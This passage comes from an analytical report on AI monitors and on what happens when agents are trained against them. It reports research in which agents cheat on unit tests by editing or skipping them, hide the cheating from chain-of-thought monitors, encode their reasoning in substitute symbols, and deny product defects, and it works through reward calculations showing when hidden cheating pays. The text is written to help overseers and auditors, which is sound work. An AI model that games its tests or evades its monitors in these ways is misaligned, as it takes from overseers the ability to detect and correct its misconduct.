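Arena disputed much of this in *Our response*. It correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Its better argument is that the benefit is small. By its analysis, a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Arena also said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could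 test privately if there was capacity. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

The same luck would affect the coding firm from the earlier example. Suppose it tries ten equally good versions of its agent on 1,000 runs each, and they average about 24 flags. The version with the fewest flags will typically have about 17. A manager who picks it will report an improvement of nearly 30% that doesn't exist, and flags will return to about 24 per 1,000 runs once the agent is in use.

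Fresh data corrects a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the version really does suit the scorer better. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. A model like that can keep its high score however many people vote. The Decoder quotes the platform as calling such optimisation "a positive thing". That is reasonable for a leaderboard meant to measure what people like, but a monitor is supposed to measure misconduct, and an agent whose misconduct it can't recognise will keep its low flag count however many new runs there are.

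Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a model on different amounts of data from the leaderboard. The copy trained on none of it won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival on a set of 500 prompts from the site. The copy whose training mix was 70% leaderboard data won 49.9%, though it scored slightly lower on a separate test of general knowledge (65.9%, against 66.5%). Arena objected that an AI model had judged these comparisons, so the result was weak evidence about human voters. But the experiment is more relevant to AI monitors than to the leaderboard, because a monitor is also a model acting as judge.

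### What carries over to AI monitors

The Volkswagen and Gujarat cases both came to light when someone repeated a measurement in conditions the firm had not prepared for. An outside principal can do something similar by checking runs that the operator's monitor passed, but this is harder. The engineers in California measured exhaust directly, whatever the car's software was doing. Someone who reviews an agent's runs can only judge what the agent did, and may miss the same things as the monitor. Outsiders can also test a car on a public road without asking its maker. An agent's records usually sit on the operator's systems, so an outsider needs the operator's permission or a legal right to see them.

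The speed at which agents can change makes this harder still. Volkswagen sold the cars covered by the first notice over seven model years, so tests on two of them revealed a problem with hundreds of thousands. An operator can retrain an agent or rewrite its instructions in a fraction of that time, so a check in spring may reveal little about the agent at work in summer. The operator can also rehearse far more often than Meta, which chose among a few dozen versions, because reinforcement learning can use a monitor's score on every practice run.

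Investigators may also find less evidence of intent than they did at Volkswagen, whose cars contained settings with no honest purpose that the company had to explain. If training has taught an agent to avoid a monitor's flags, its weights won't contain a readable line of code that proves it. The best evidence may be the operator's records of which behavior it rewarded and which versions of the agent it discarded.

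The comparison is too harsh on AI operators in one respect, because an operator often wants its monitor to work, at least for misconduct that would hurt the operator itself. Volkswagen needed the certificate and had little use for an accurate emissions reading, and the plants in Gujarat had little use for an honest audit. An AI operator is more like the companies on the leaderboard, which wanted a high score but also wanted to learn which of their models people preferred. Taking away all its monitors would deprive it of useful information, and it might willingly accept a second monitor that it can't see. When misconduct would hurt only customers or strangers, the operator's position is much closer to Volkswagen's.

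## What training against a monitor does to an agent

Training alone can produce an agent that misbehaves and still passes its monitor, without anyone programming it to do so. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran the experiment that most later work builds on. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they first measured how well a monitor caught a cheating agent, then trained an agent against the monitor.

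### What the monitor caught before training against it

While OpenAI was training what was then its most capable model, the researchers had GPT-4o read the agent's runs as they happened. As in the earlier example, the agent had to make all the unit tests pass, and it found two ways to pass them without doing the work. It either exploited a bug that let it exit the program before all the tests had run or made the program skip tests. Both cheats spread to nearly every training task, and the researchers stopped them by fixing the bugs that allowed them.

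Other cheats worked only on particular tasks. The agent wrote empty placeholders where the tests were weak, altered libraries that the tests relied on, and copied expected answers out of test files. In one task it recovered a reference solution left there by mistake.

The two widespread cheats left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a simple search and use the results to check the monitors.

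| Monitor and what it read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Share of flags that were one of these two cheats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning and actions | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed cheats from 40% to 5%. The last column makes the monitors look less accurate than they were, because they also flagged other kinds of cheating. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, often failed to give a verdict, so its low recall may reflect trouble following instructions.

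The 95% recall applies to two cheats simple enough to find with a text search, and nobody knows the recall for subtler ones. Baker and colleagues also looked at two runs that GPT-4o wrongly passed. It had identified the cheat in both, but in one it gave the agent credit for some correct code, and in the other it treated the skipped tests as optional.

### What changed when the verdict entered the reward

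The second experiment used a less capable agent and tasks in which the researchers could count the cheating. The agent was able to edit the tests, though the researchers had instructed it not to. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure missed other cheats, such as writing the expected answers into the program, but agents seemed to learn to edit the tests most easily. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the reasoning, so that the researchers could isolate the effect of the penalty on that text.

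One agent was rewarded only for passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on, but it wrote down its plans so openly that by the halfway point the monitor caught almost every case. A second agent was rewarded only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. It solved more tasks honestly than the first agent and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one typical run, the agent reasoned about plausible repairs and files to check, then changed a test so that it would pass. The paper plots the cheating rates without stating them as numbers, so the size of the reduction is hard to judge.

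The coding firm in the earlier example also had both fewer violations and much lower recall. Researchers call this obfuscation, meaning that misconduct continues while the evidence a monitor relies on disappears or becomes misleading.

A monitor that could see the agent's actions might well have detected the edited tests. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheats worked only because their monitor could not see them, and that complicated cheats may be harder for an agent to carry out without written reasoning. Their experiment therefore shows that a penalty can remove the evidence from an agent's reasoning, but not that recall would fall as far for a monitor that reads everything.

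### Light and heavy optimisation

Optimisation pressure is any process that makes an agent more likely to behave in ways a monitor scores well. To see how the amount of pressure mattered, the researchers compared training an agent against the monitor with using the monitor only as a filter. With the filter, the agent could attempt a task up to 32 times and submit the first attempt the monitor accepted.

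Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the agent trained only to pass the tests, and it cheated no more often, even when both used the filter. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly, while the other agent's share stayed low. By the middle of training, the agent trained against the monitor almost always got a solution past the filter. The other agent often failed with all 32 of its attempts, which is inconvenient for an operator but at least reveals a problem.

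An operator that applies a little pressure may not know when to stop. The researchers could see the turning point only because they had built tasks in which they could count the cheating, and most operators have no such count. A falling flag rate can't replace it, as the coding firm's figures showed. Operators also can't safely copy the figure of one quarter because, as Schulz points out, nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare the pressure in different training processes. OpenAI advised frontier model developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning and to treat even light pressure with "extreme caution".

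Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs, a "monitorability tax" that Delaney and colleagues also describe. In this experiment, a developer that did not penalize the reasoning would give up the extra honest solutions that the penalty produced. If it used the monitor as a filter instead, it would also pay for up to 32 attempts at each task. In return, its monitor would still catch most of the cheating. A developer that only wants presentable reasoning can avoid the tax by showing users a summary, but one that wants a more capable or cheaper model may have no such alternative.

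### Why hiding can pay better than honesty

The simplest way to put a monitor into the reward is to subtract its score from the reward for the task:

R = r − λm

Here *r* is the task reward, *m* is the monitor's score and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the score counts. In this invented example, *m* is 1 if the monitor flags the work and 0 otherwise, so the average of *m* is the flag rate. Honest work earns 0.6 on average because the agent sometimes fails, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of it. Cheating always earns 1. The monitor flags 90% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating.

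| | Task reward | Flag rate | R at λ = 0 | R at λ = 1 | R at λ = 5 | R at λ = 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Open cheating | 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 | −3.50 | −4.40 |
| Hidden cheating | 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A penalty of λ = 1 makes open cheating the least rewarding of the three options, as the operator intended, but hidden cheating earns far more than honest work. Honest work earns more than open cheating once λ passes about 0.45, but it earns more than hidden cheating only when 0.6 − 0.02λ is greater than 1 − 0.1λ, which requires λ to exceed 5. Between those two values, the penalty eliminates open cheating but leaves hidden cheating as the most rewarding choice.

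The threshold of 5 is the extra task reward from cheating (0.4) divided by the difference between the flag rates for hidden cheating and honest work (0.08). The threshold rises as the agent gets better at hiding its cheating. If the monitor flags hidden cheating only 4% of the time, λ must exceed 20. If it flags hidden cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough to deter it. The near-zero recall in OpenAI's experiment suggests that training can push an agent close to that point.

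OpenAI's researchers gave the reward only when the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag, rather than subtracting a penalty. With the numbers above, and with false alarms equally likely on successful and failed attempts, that rule gives about 0.59 for honest work, 0.10 for open cheating and 0.90 for hidden cheating, almost the same as at λ = 1.

Researchers at Google DeepMind describe the underlying conflict in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026). A reward for the result shapes the computation that produces it, while a reward for the reasoning text shapes only what the agent writes. If cheating earns the most reward for the result, but reasoning that mentions cheating earns less, training pushes the agent to cheat without mentioning it. In their experiments, monitorability collapsed when the two rewards conflicted in this way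 and stayed high when they were compatible.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes the agent can already hide its cheating. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the agent tries, so an agent that never tries hidden cheating can't learn it, however large the reward. It may instead move from open cheating to honest work and stay there. This may also explain the early improvement in OpenAI's experiment, if the agent gave up open cheating before it discovered how to hide it. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards were much harder to optimise than compatible ones, and think this helps explain why some earlier experiments found no hiding.

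The calculation also assumes that the agent is able to do the tasks without cheating. If the tasks are so hard that honest work earns only 0.05, it scores 0.03 at λ = 1, less than even open cheating at 0.10. Honest work would score higher than hidden cheating only above λ = 11.9, where both would score below zero and an agent that did nothing would do best. If honest work earned 0.9 instead, the threshold would fall from the original 5 to 1.25. An operator can therefore reduce the pressure to hide cheating by choosing tasks that the agent can do properly, without changing the monitor.

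### When the agent still needs the reasoning

The agent in OpenAI's experiment may not have needed to write anything down before changing a test. Longer tasks could be safer if the agent can't carry out its plan without putting it into words. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model needs its written reasoning to do the task and training penalises some of the words in that reasoning. The reward had the form above, a task reward minus a penalty for forbidden strings.

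In one task, a small open model had to track which side of a coin was showing after a series of flips. The penalty applied to the words for the two sides. In the successful run, the model replaced those words with other symbols and still answered 98% of 320 questions correctly. When the researchers inserted one of the new symbols at the start of the reasoning, whether or not it was right, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. Inserting neutral text made no difference. The model was still working out the answer in its reasoning, using symbols that the penalty did not cover.

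A multiplication task gave a similar result. The researchers extended the list of forbidden strings twice, eventually to about 70, and each time the model kept its method and found a substitute string. In a third task, about characters in stories, they penalised certain names. The model began to disguise names almost immediately, and the habit extended to names that had never appeared in training.

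Skaf and colleagues used a very crude monitor that only matched strings, so a language model reading the same text might have recognised many of the substitutes. The words the monitor penalised were also harmless. Even so, the results weaken the reassurance offered by Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force a model to write out some of its reasoning. They suggest that a model can do so without keeping the text readable to the monitor that penalises it.

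Only one of three coin runs learned to satisfy both parts of the reward within six hours, despite careful tuning. The researchers took this, along with other tests, as weak evidence that current models have trouble discovering such solutions unaided. But trying again was cheap, as each multiplication run took 60 to 110 minutes on hardware that cost $7.98 an hour, for a total of roughly $8 to $15.

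### What later work confirmed and qualified

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern that OpenAI found, in a smaller coding experiment with open models. The model could see two tests for each problem, and a third, hidden test checked whether its program really worked. When the reward included the monitor's verdict, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. It then went back to cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. The researchers had first shown the model some examples of cheating, so the experiment shows little about how often an agent would discover cheating by itself.

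They also ran two mathematical tasks with flaws that let the model earn rewards for worthless answers. The monitor's accuracy on these tasks dropped sharply even when the reward ignored the monitor, and dropped further when the reward included the monitor. An agent's reasoning can therefore become misleading even if its operator never trains it against the monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* adds that training against a monitor that sees only the agent's outputs can also make its reasoning misleading.

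Anwar and colleagues also tested a remedy, an extra reward for reasoning that helps predict the answer. For each of 16 attempts at a problem, they compared the probability of that attempt's answer given its own reasoning with the answer's average probability given the reasoning from all 16. They based the extra reward on the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, adjusted for the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the ratio is 4. If the reasoning has nothing to do with the answer, the ratio is close to 1 and the extra reward is close to zero.

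With this added to the reward, the model gradually stopped cheating in the coding task and never began in one of the two mathematical tasks. In the other mathematical task, it cheated less but didn't stop. The method needs no labelled examples of misconduct, which makes it practical for operators. A model might try to game the reward by repeating its answer in its reasoning. To test this, the researchers told a much larger model how the reward worked, and that model deliberately tried to exploit it in only about 1% of attempts.

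The remedy did worse in a harsher test, which rewarded models for solving simple equations while misleading the monitor about whether they would succeed. Without the extra reward, a model with 3 billion weights misled the monitor almost every time, but its accuracy on the equations fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. A model with 7 billion weights didn't have this trade-off. A stricter instruction to the monitor slowed the larger model down, but the model eventually misled the monitor in 90% of cases. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but an operator shouldn't assume that an agent that learns to mislead its monitor will become noticeably worse at its job.

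The extra reward had mixed results for the smaller model. In five runs, the model stopped misleading the monitor once, partly misled it three times, and once wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow but failed at the equations. The extra reward can't rule out unreadable reasoning, because the reward depends on whether the model itself can use the reasoning, even if no one else can read it. For the larger model, the extra reward almost completely restored the monitor's accuracy, but only when combined with the stricter instruction.

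### Why possession of the weights adds to the pressure

OpenAI's agent learned to hide from its monitor through training that used only the monitor's verdicts, not its weights. An operator that receives a score for each practice run therefore has enough access to repeat the experiment. None of these studies directly compared access to scores with access to weights, but the way training works gives good reason to expect that an operator with the weights could put stronger pressure on the agent to evade the monitor, with less compute.

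Cost matters because training needs many scores. Anwar and colleagues' coding task used 1,500 training steps, and Skaf and colleagues' coin task used 256 attempts per step. A training run combining those figures would need 384,000 scores, equal to nearly four months of ordinary traffic for the coding firm's agent, which makes 100,000 runs a month. An outside principal supplying the scores could notice the volume, charge for it, delay the scores or refuse to provide them. An operator with its own copy of the monitor faces none of these limits and pays only for computing.

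The weights also give the operator more information from each attempt. A common training method, which Anwar and colleagues used, compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If the monitor flags all 16 attempts in a group, the verdicts are identical and the agent learns nothing from them about avoiding flags. A monitor that flags 99% of attempts would flag every attempt in about 85% of groups. An operator with the weights can see the monitor's suspicion score for each attempt, and can use it to rank attempts that received the same verdict. It can also calculate which parts of a record raised the score.

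A detailed numerical score reveals to the operator some of what it could learn from the monitor's weights. An outside principal that has to return something for each run would therefore put less pressure on the agent by returning only a verdict, and even less by also limiting how many verdicts the operator can request.

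## Deciding whether a monitor may be used in training

OpenAI's agent learned to hide its cheating once a clean verdict from the monitor counted towards its reward. In other experiments, a similar reward made models more honest. If an operator wants to train on a monitor's verdicts, an outside principal needs a way to predict which result to expect. Researchers have found several conditions that affect the result, but none that determines it.

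### Whether an honest account can earn the reward

Kaufmann and colleagues, whose idea of conflicting rewards helped explain OpenAI's result, classify cases before training begins by comparing the reward on the agent's results with the reward on its chain of thought (CoT). They ask whether reasoning that scores well could also truthfully describe the work that produces the results.

| Relation between the two rewards | Example of a reward on the reasoning | Predicted effect on monitorability |
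|---|---|---|
| Aligned: reasoning that scores well also leads to better work | A reward for each sound step in a proof | Improves |
| Independent: some truthful reasoning scores well | A reward for writing entirely in capitals | None |
| In conflict: no truthful reasoning scores well | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating earns the most | Falls |

An agent rewarded for capitals can still write, in capitals, that it is about to cheat, so the monitor loses nothing.

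The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks. In one, the model planted a hidden weakness in some code, and in the other it kept track of a flipped coin. The results matched their predictions. One of the conflicting rewards simply penalised length. The model needed room to keep track of the coin, so it used abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. An operator that shortens reasoning to save money could therefore create a conflict without penalising any mention of misconduct.

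The scheme gives an outside principal a useful question to ask, but the operator may not know the answer. A penalty for reasoning about cheating does no harm if honest work is rewarded as highly as cheating, because an honest agent can then satisfy both rewards. The rewards conflict if the task has a loophole that is rewarded more highly than honest work. The coding firm in the earlier example could inspect its tasks, find no such loophole and classify its rewards as compatible in good faith. The firm would be wrong if the 50 violations a month that its monitor missed came from loopholes the firm had never noticed.

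Kaufmann and colleagues also assume that the model's reasoning starts out transparent, and they deal mainly with tasks for which the model needs its CoT. A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions is harder to classify, because its verdict doesn't belong solely to either part of the reward. Still, the scheme supports the view that rewarding an agent for readable reasoning is probably much less risky than penalising it for incriminating reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post that argues for being more open to training against monitors, draws the same distinction.

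### How good the monitor is and how far the agent can drift

The post describes two studies by the research group FAR in which training against a monitor sometimes produced honesty. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, the monitor was a lie detector that read the model's activations, and the training favoured lies that the detector missed. After reinforcement learning, models lied more than 85% of the time if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time if it caught more than about 80%.

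The more hidden cheating a monitor detects, the smaller the penalty needed to discourage it. In the earlier calculation, the monitor flagged 10% of hidden cheating, and the penalty λ had to exceed 5 before honest work earned more reward than cheating. If the monitor flagged 70%, a penalty of about 0.6 would be enough. But that 70% has to hold for the misconduct the agent turns to during training, which the monitor's recall on the agent's earlier misconduct may not predict.

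Weak detectors did less damage when training used strong regularisation, which penalises a model for drifting away from its behaviour before training. This worked because the starting model was honest. If an agent already cheats, the same penalty would keep it close to that behaviour. Regularisation also limits what an agent can learn about its job, so an operator that wants a more capable agent has a reason to weaken the penalty.

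Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied these conditions together in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. They trained models on coding tasks where the models could learn to cheat, and penalised them whenever a deception probe flagged them. Some models kept cheating, but their activations changed so that the probe no longer reacted. Others wrote answers that made the cheating look justified. Training produced honest models when both the regularisation and the penalty were high enough. This complicates OpenAI's advice to treat even light pressure on the reasoning with extreme caution, because a heavy penalty could be safer than a light one if the monitor is strong and regularisation keeps the agent from drifting far. The advice may still hold, since it concerns reasoning text rather than activations, and few operators know in advance how strong the regularisation and penalty need to be.

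The result can depend on chance even when the settings are the same. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a small open model on a coding task with a loophole. Their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its answer, since a cheating model tended to settle early. They ran two versions of the monitor three times each, changing only the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

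In three of the six runs, the model ended up cheating on 9% to 16% of attempts. In the other three it cheated on 88% to 94%, close to the 98% in a run without a monitor. The median suspicion score was zero in all six. For one of the monitors, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score. The researchers could distinguish the runs with little cheating from the others only with extra tests that the model never saw.

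Zhou and Tao used weak regularisation, with which Taufeeque and colleagues had often found evasion, so other settings might have produced fewer bad runs. The good runs may also have looked good only because training stopped after 120 steps.

A third monitor, a probe, failed because of a simple mistake. It had passed the same preliminary test as the others, but during training it read a different point in the record from the one used in that test. Its scores were close to zero from the first recorded step, and the model cheated on more than 95% of attempts in every run. An operator could make this mistake without intending to deceive anyone, and the flag rate would look excellent from the first day.

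### The argument for training on several monitors

The post begins its case for training on monitors by noting that developers already routinely reward models for answers that a person or another model judges to be good. That judgment is an imperfect proxy for the behaviour developers want, but the post's author thinks that training on it has made today's models helpful and honest in most contexts. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, quoted in the post, argues that all training puts pressure on some proxy. He sees no principled reason to allow this for a model's behaviour but forbid it for the model's internals, and would rather test which proxies survive that pressure.

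Using several different monitors should make evasion harder. If two monitors each miss 20% of misconduct and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If both miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. Two monitors that use the same underlying model with slightly different instructions may well miss mostly the same cases.

An Anthropic experiment described in the post gives some support for combining monitors. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant flaws in code without being caught. When they penalised detection by a monitor that read only the finished code, or by one that also read the model's reasoning, the model used its reasoning to get better at the task. When they used both monitors at once, the model couldn't use its reasoning to improve without alerting the monitor that read it. But the experiment tested only one model, from early 2025, so it doesn't show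 that later models would also fail to learn evasion.

An operator can also respond to a flag without penalising the agent. The post suggests identifying the general principle the agent broke, then training the agent on examples of reasoning that follows that principle. The operator can also repair the task. Neither approach directly rewards the agent for escaping detection, although repairing only the faults a monitor finds still favours the ones it misses.

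thezvi takes the strict opposite view. A developer should train only on the final output and never on any technique it uses to inspect how the model got there, because the training will destroy the technique just when the developer needs it. Bronson Schoen, another researcher quoted in the post, is mainly concerned with having a detector that played no part in training. Without one, a developer can't tell whether it has removed the misconduct or only the signs of it. He also worries that laboratories will treat a useful training method as safe until someone proves otherwise, when they should have to show that it's safe before they use it.

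The post accepts that it may be very important to reserve some monitors for evaluation, but suggests that a developer with a wide enough variety of monitors might train on all of them. That would leave an outside principal in a poor position, because it would have only monitors that the agent had learned to satisfy, however many there were. The developer could at least study its own records of the training.

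### How filtering changes the odds

A published formula makes the argument against such training more precise. Suppose that a developer doesn't know which of three kinds of agent its training will produce. There is a 60% chance that the agent will be aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended and isn't deceptive. There is a 30% chance that it will be misaligned in ways the monitor can catch, and a 10% chance that it will be misaligned in ways the monitor can't. In the simplest case, training against the monitor eliminates the catchable kind and has no other effect. The chance of an uncatchable agent is then:

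P(uncatchable after training) = P(uncatchable) / [P(aligned) + P(uncatchable)] = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

The chance of an aligned agent also rises, from 60% to 86%. Whether the training is an improvement overall depends on what the developer would otherwise have done with a misaligned agent that the monitor could catch. If the developer would have ignored the flags and used the agent anyway, training lowers the chance of using a misaligned agent from 40% to 14%. If it would have withdrawn the flagged agent, training raises that chance from 10% to 14%, because the only misaligned agents it would have used are those the monitor couldn't catch. Training against the monitor therefore makes more sense for a developer that makes poor use of the monitor's flags.

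The formula includes a correction for the hope that training will also make the agent better. Before training, an aligned agent is six times as likely as an uncatchable one. Let *R* be the factor by which training multiplies those odds. In the simple case above, *R* = 1. *R* will be higher if the agent learns honesty as a general habit and lower if it learns to evade detection.

| R | Odds of aligned to uncatchable | Chance of an aligned agent | Chance of an uncatchable agent |
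|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 5% |

Training leaves the chance of an uncatchable agent no higher than before only if:

R ≥ 1 + P(catchable) / P(aligned)

With these figures, *R* must be at least 1 + 0.3/0.6 = 1.5. If the chance of a catchable agent were 60% and the chance of an aligned one 30%, *R* would have to be at least 3. So the more often a monitor finds misaligned agents, the stronger the case for training has to be. Although more flags give the developer more examples to train on, they also mean that training has more catchable agents to change, some of which may become uncatchable instead of aligned.

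Nobody has a reliable way to measure *R*. A developer could train against some monitors and check the agent with others that make unrelated mistakes, but some researchers doubt that enough such monitors exist. The formula also assumes that a monitor either always or never catches a given kind of misconduct, whereas a real monitor may catch it only some of the time.

Even so, the formula helps separate ordinary failures from dangerous ones. If the coding firm's agent often takes small, sloppy shortcuts, training on the flagged cases may be reasonable, since the firm gains little from seeing the same fault every week. If the agent tries to switch off its monitoring, the warning is far more valuable than a record without flags, and the firm should stop using the agent and find out why it tried.

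### Rejecting agents instead of training them

A developer can also use a monitor to decide which models to keep, without putting the monitor's verdict into the reward. The post summarises an example by Matt MacDermott in which 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries 100 ideas and discards every model that fails, about nine aligned models and nine misaligned ones remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains its models to pass the test, and the test is easy to get round, they all pass and the chance stays at about 10%.

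To get the better odds, the developer has to throw away 82 of its 100 models. That may be practical for a firm adjusting a small model but not for a laboratory whose training runs take months. The calculation also assumes that the developer picks its next idea without learning from the last failure. A developer that studies each failed test and designs the next model to pass is optimising against the test again, only more slowly.

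### Rewarding the agent for being caught

In most of these experiments, the agent received more reward when the monitor judged its behavior clean. An operator could instead reward the agent when the monitor's verdict is correct, so that an agent that cheats does better if its reasoning reveals the cheating. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) compared training incentives. According to Zhou and Tao, it found that adversarial incentives reduced monitorability even after controlling for how accurately the model did its tasks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding the monitor's accuracy produced only limited and inconsistent gains. It suggests that a reward based only on whether the monitor was right may give the model too little guidance about how to change its reasoning.

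Such a reward also requires someone to know the truth about every practice run. The method described earlier, which rewards reasoning that helps predict the agent's own answer, does not require this. In the original experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the two methods ended with about the same monitor accuracy on the coding task and one of the mathematical tasks.

The method relies on mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the task already reveals. Anwar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning:

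gain in accuracy ≤ √(2I)

Here *I* is the information that the reasoning carries about the misconduct, measured in units called nats. If *I* is 0.02, reading the reasoning can improve even a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The training, however, increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the whole output, and some of that may have nothing to do with misconduct. More mutual information therefore makes better monitoring possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, an agent could explain its choice of programming style in great detail and leave out the rule it was breaking.

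*Monitorability Is Trainable* turns the method into a separate stage after ordinary training, with no task reward and no monitor. This stage concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so that an agent can't score well by being very open in easy cases. It also limits how much the output that follows a given piece of reasoning may change, which discourages the agent from giving familiar words a new, private meaning.

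The researchers tried this on two models that had already learned to hide misconduct. One was a customer-support agent that had learned concealment from documents and denied known product defects. The other had learned to cheat on coding tests while training penalised it for being caught. The last column below is the average rate of misconduct multiplied by the share that the monitor missed, so it is only approximate.

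| | Rate of misconduct | Monitor's recall | Missed misconduct per 100 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Support agent, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34 |
| Support agent, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2 |
| Coding agent, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85 |
| Coding agent, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17 |

The support agent's figures cover only cases in which the product had a defect. Both agents misbehaved less and became easier to catch, whereas recall fell in OpenAI's experiment. But neither agent became trustworthy. The support agent had denied defects in only 0.7% of cases before it learned concealment, and the monitor still missed most of the coding agent's remaining cheating.

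Without the limit on changes to the output, the support agent completely stopped denying defects. The coding agent cheated on only 10.7% of attempts and the monitor's recall rose to 54.5%, but the monitor's false-alarm rate was 20.1%, compared with 3.9% with the limit. Only about a fifth of the coding agent's programs worked, compared with nearly half with the limit. Much of the fall in cheating seems to have come from the agent passing fewer tests of any kind.

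The training can make an agent admit to what it was already doing, or it can change what the agent does. Further tests on the coding agent pointed mainly to a change in behavior. The agent had always been able to write correct programs, and it had begun to write reasoning that led to them. This is better for a customer than an agent that behaves as before but admits it.

The method also helped with models that nobody had taught to hide anything. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether its answer would be safe. The method raised their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe answers equal weight, by 3 to 11 percentage points. It still reached only 66% to 75%, which is too low to rely on without other checks.

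Operators that have shortened their agents' reasoning to save money may find another result more persuasive. On a set of hard science questions, the training recovered 56% of the monitorability, as rated by an AI judge, that was lost to shortening, and kept 80% of the savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%.

### Whether to trust the operator's training

An operator can train for monitorability in this way without access to anyone else's monitor. An outside principal can therefore encourage the training while keeping its own monitor out of it, and then use that monitor to check the result. In practice, though, the principal can't see which settings the operator chose or what it did to the agent afterwards. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the improvement survives further training or new pressure to evade a monitor. An operator could improve its agent,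 have it assessed, and then undo the improvement with a routine update.

The operator's own scores are weak evidence of success. In the original experiments, an AI judge rated how fully each model's reasoning accounted for its answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the coding task, the model rewarded only for passing the tests scored 0.8. The model also rewarded for a clean verdict from the monitor scored 1.7, even though it had learned to mislead the monitor. On one of the mathematical tasks, the misleading model scored 3.27 and the model given the extra reward for informative reasoning scored 3.33, a difference few buyers would notice. Every model scored close to 4 for readability.

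A score based on mutual information has its own weakness. When the researchers told a large model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of its reasoning texts that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The estimate of mutual information rose by about a quarter, which the researchers didn't regard as meaningful. But an operator that published the estimate as proof of openness would have an incentive to raise it by any means.

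Honest operators can be wrong about their own training too. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning text described how a model might learn to stop mentioning misaligned goals without changing its overall monitorability score. OpenAI's staff thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for a technical error that exposed the reasoning text of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. If a leading laboratory can train on reasoning by mistake, an operator's training records are better evidence than its sincere assurance that it didn't.

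An outside principal should therefore welcome training for monitorability, but it should not reward the operator, for example with a lower premium or fewer inspections, until it has its own evidence that the training worked. The principal needs to measure misconduct without relying on the monitor, for example with hidden tests like those that exposed Zhou and Tao's bad runs. It also needs to measure the recall of a monitor that the operator has not used in training. If misconduct falls and that recall holds steady or rises, the training has probably helped.

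## Finding the indirect and accidental routes from monitor to agent

An operator can promise in good faith that it never trains on a monitor's verdicts and still be wrong. It may have used the verdicts to choose training examples, or they may have influenced an older model that the new one is trained to imitate. Someone may also have given a grader the wrong text by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended not to grade their models' reasoning, but later discovered that they had graded some of it.

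An auditor working for an outside principal has to check each route separately, because each leaves traces in different records.

| Route from monitor to agent | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Grading only the agent's answers | The reward formula, and which parts of each run it adjusts |
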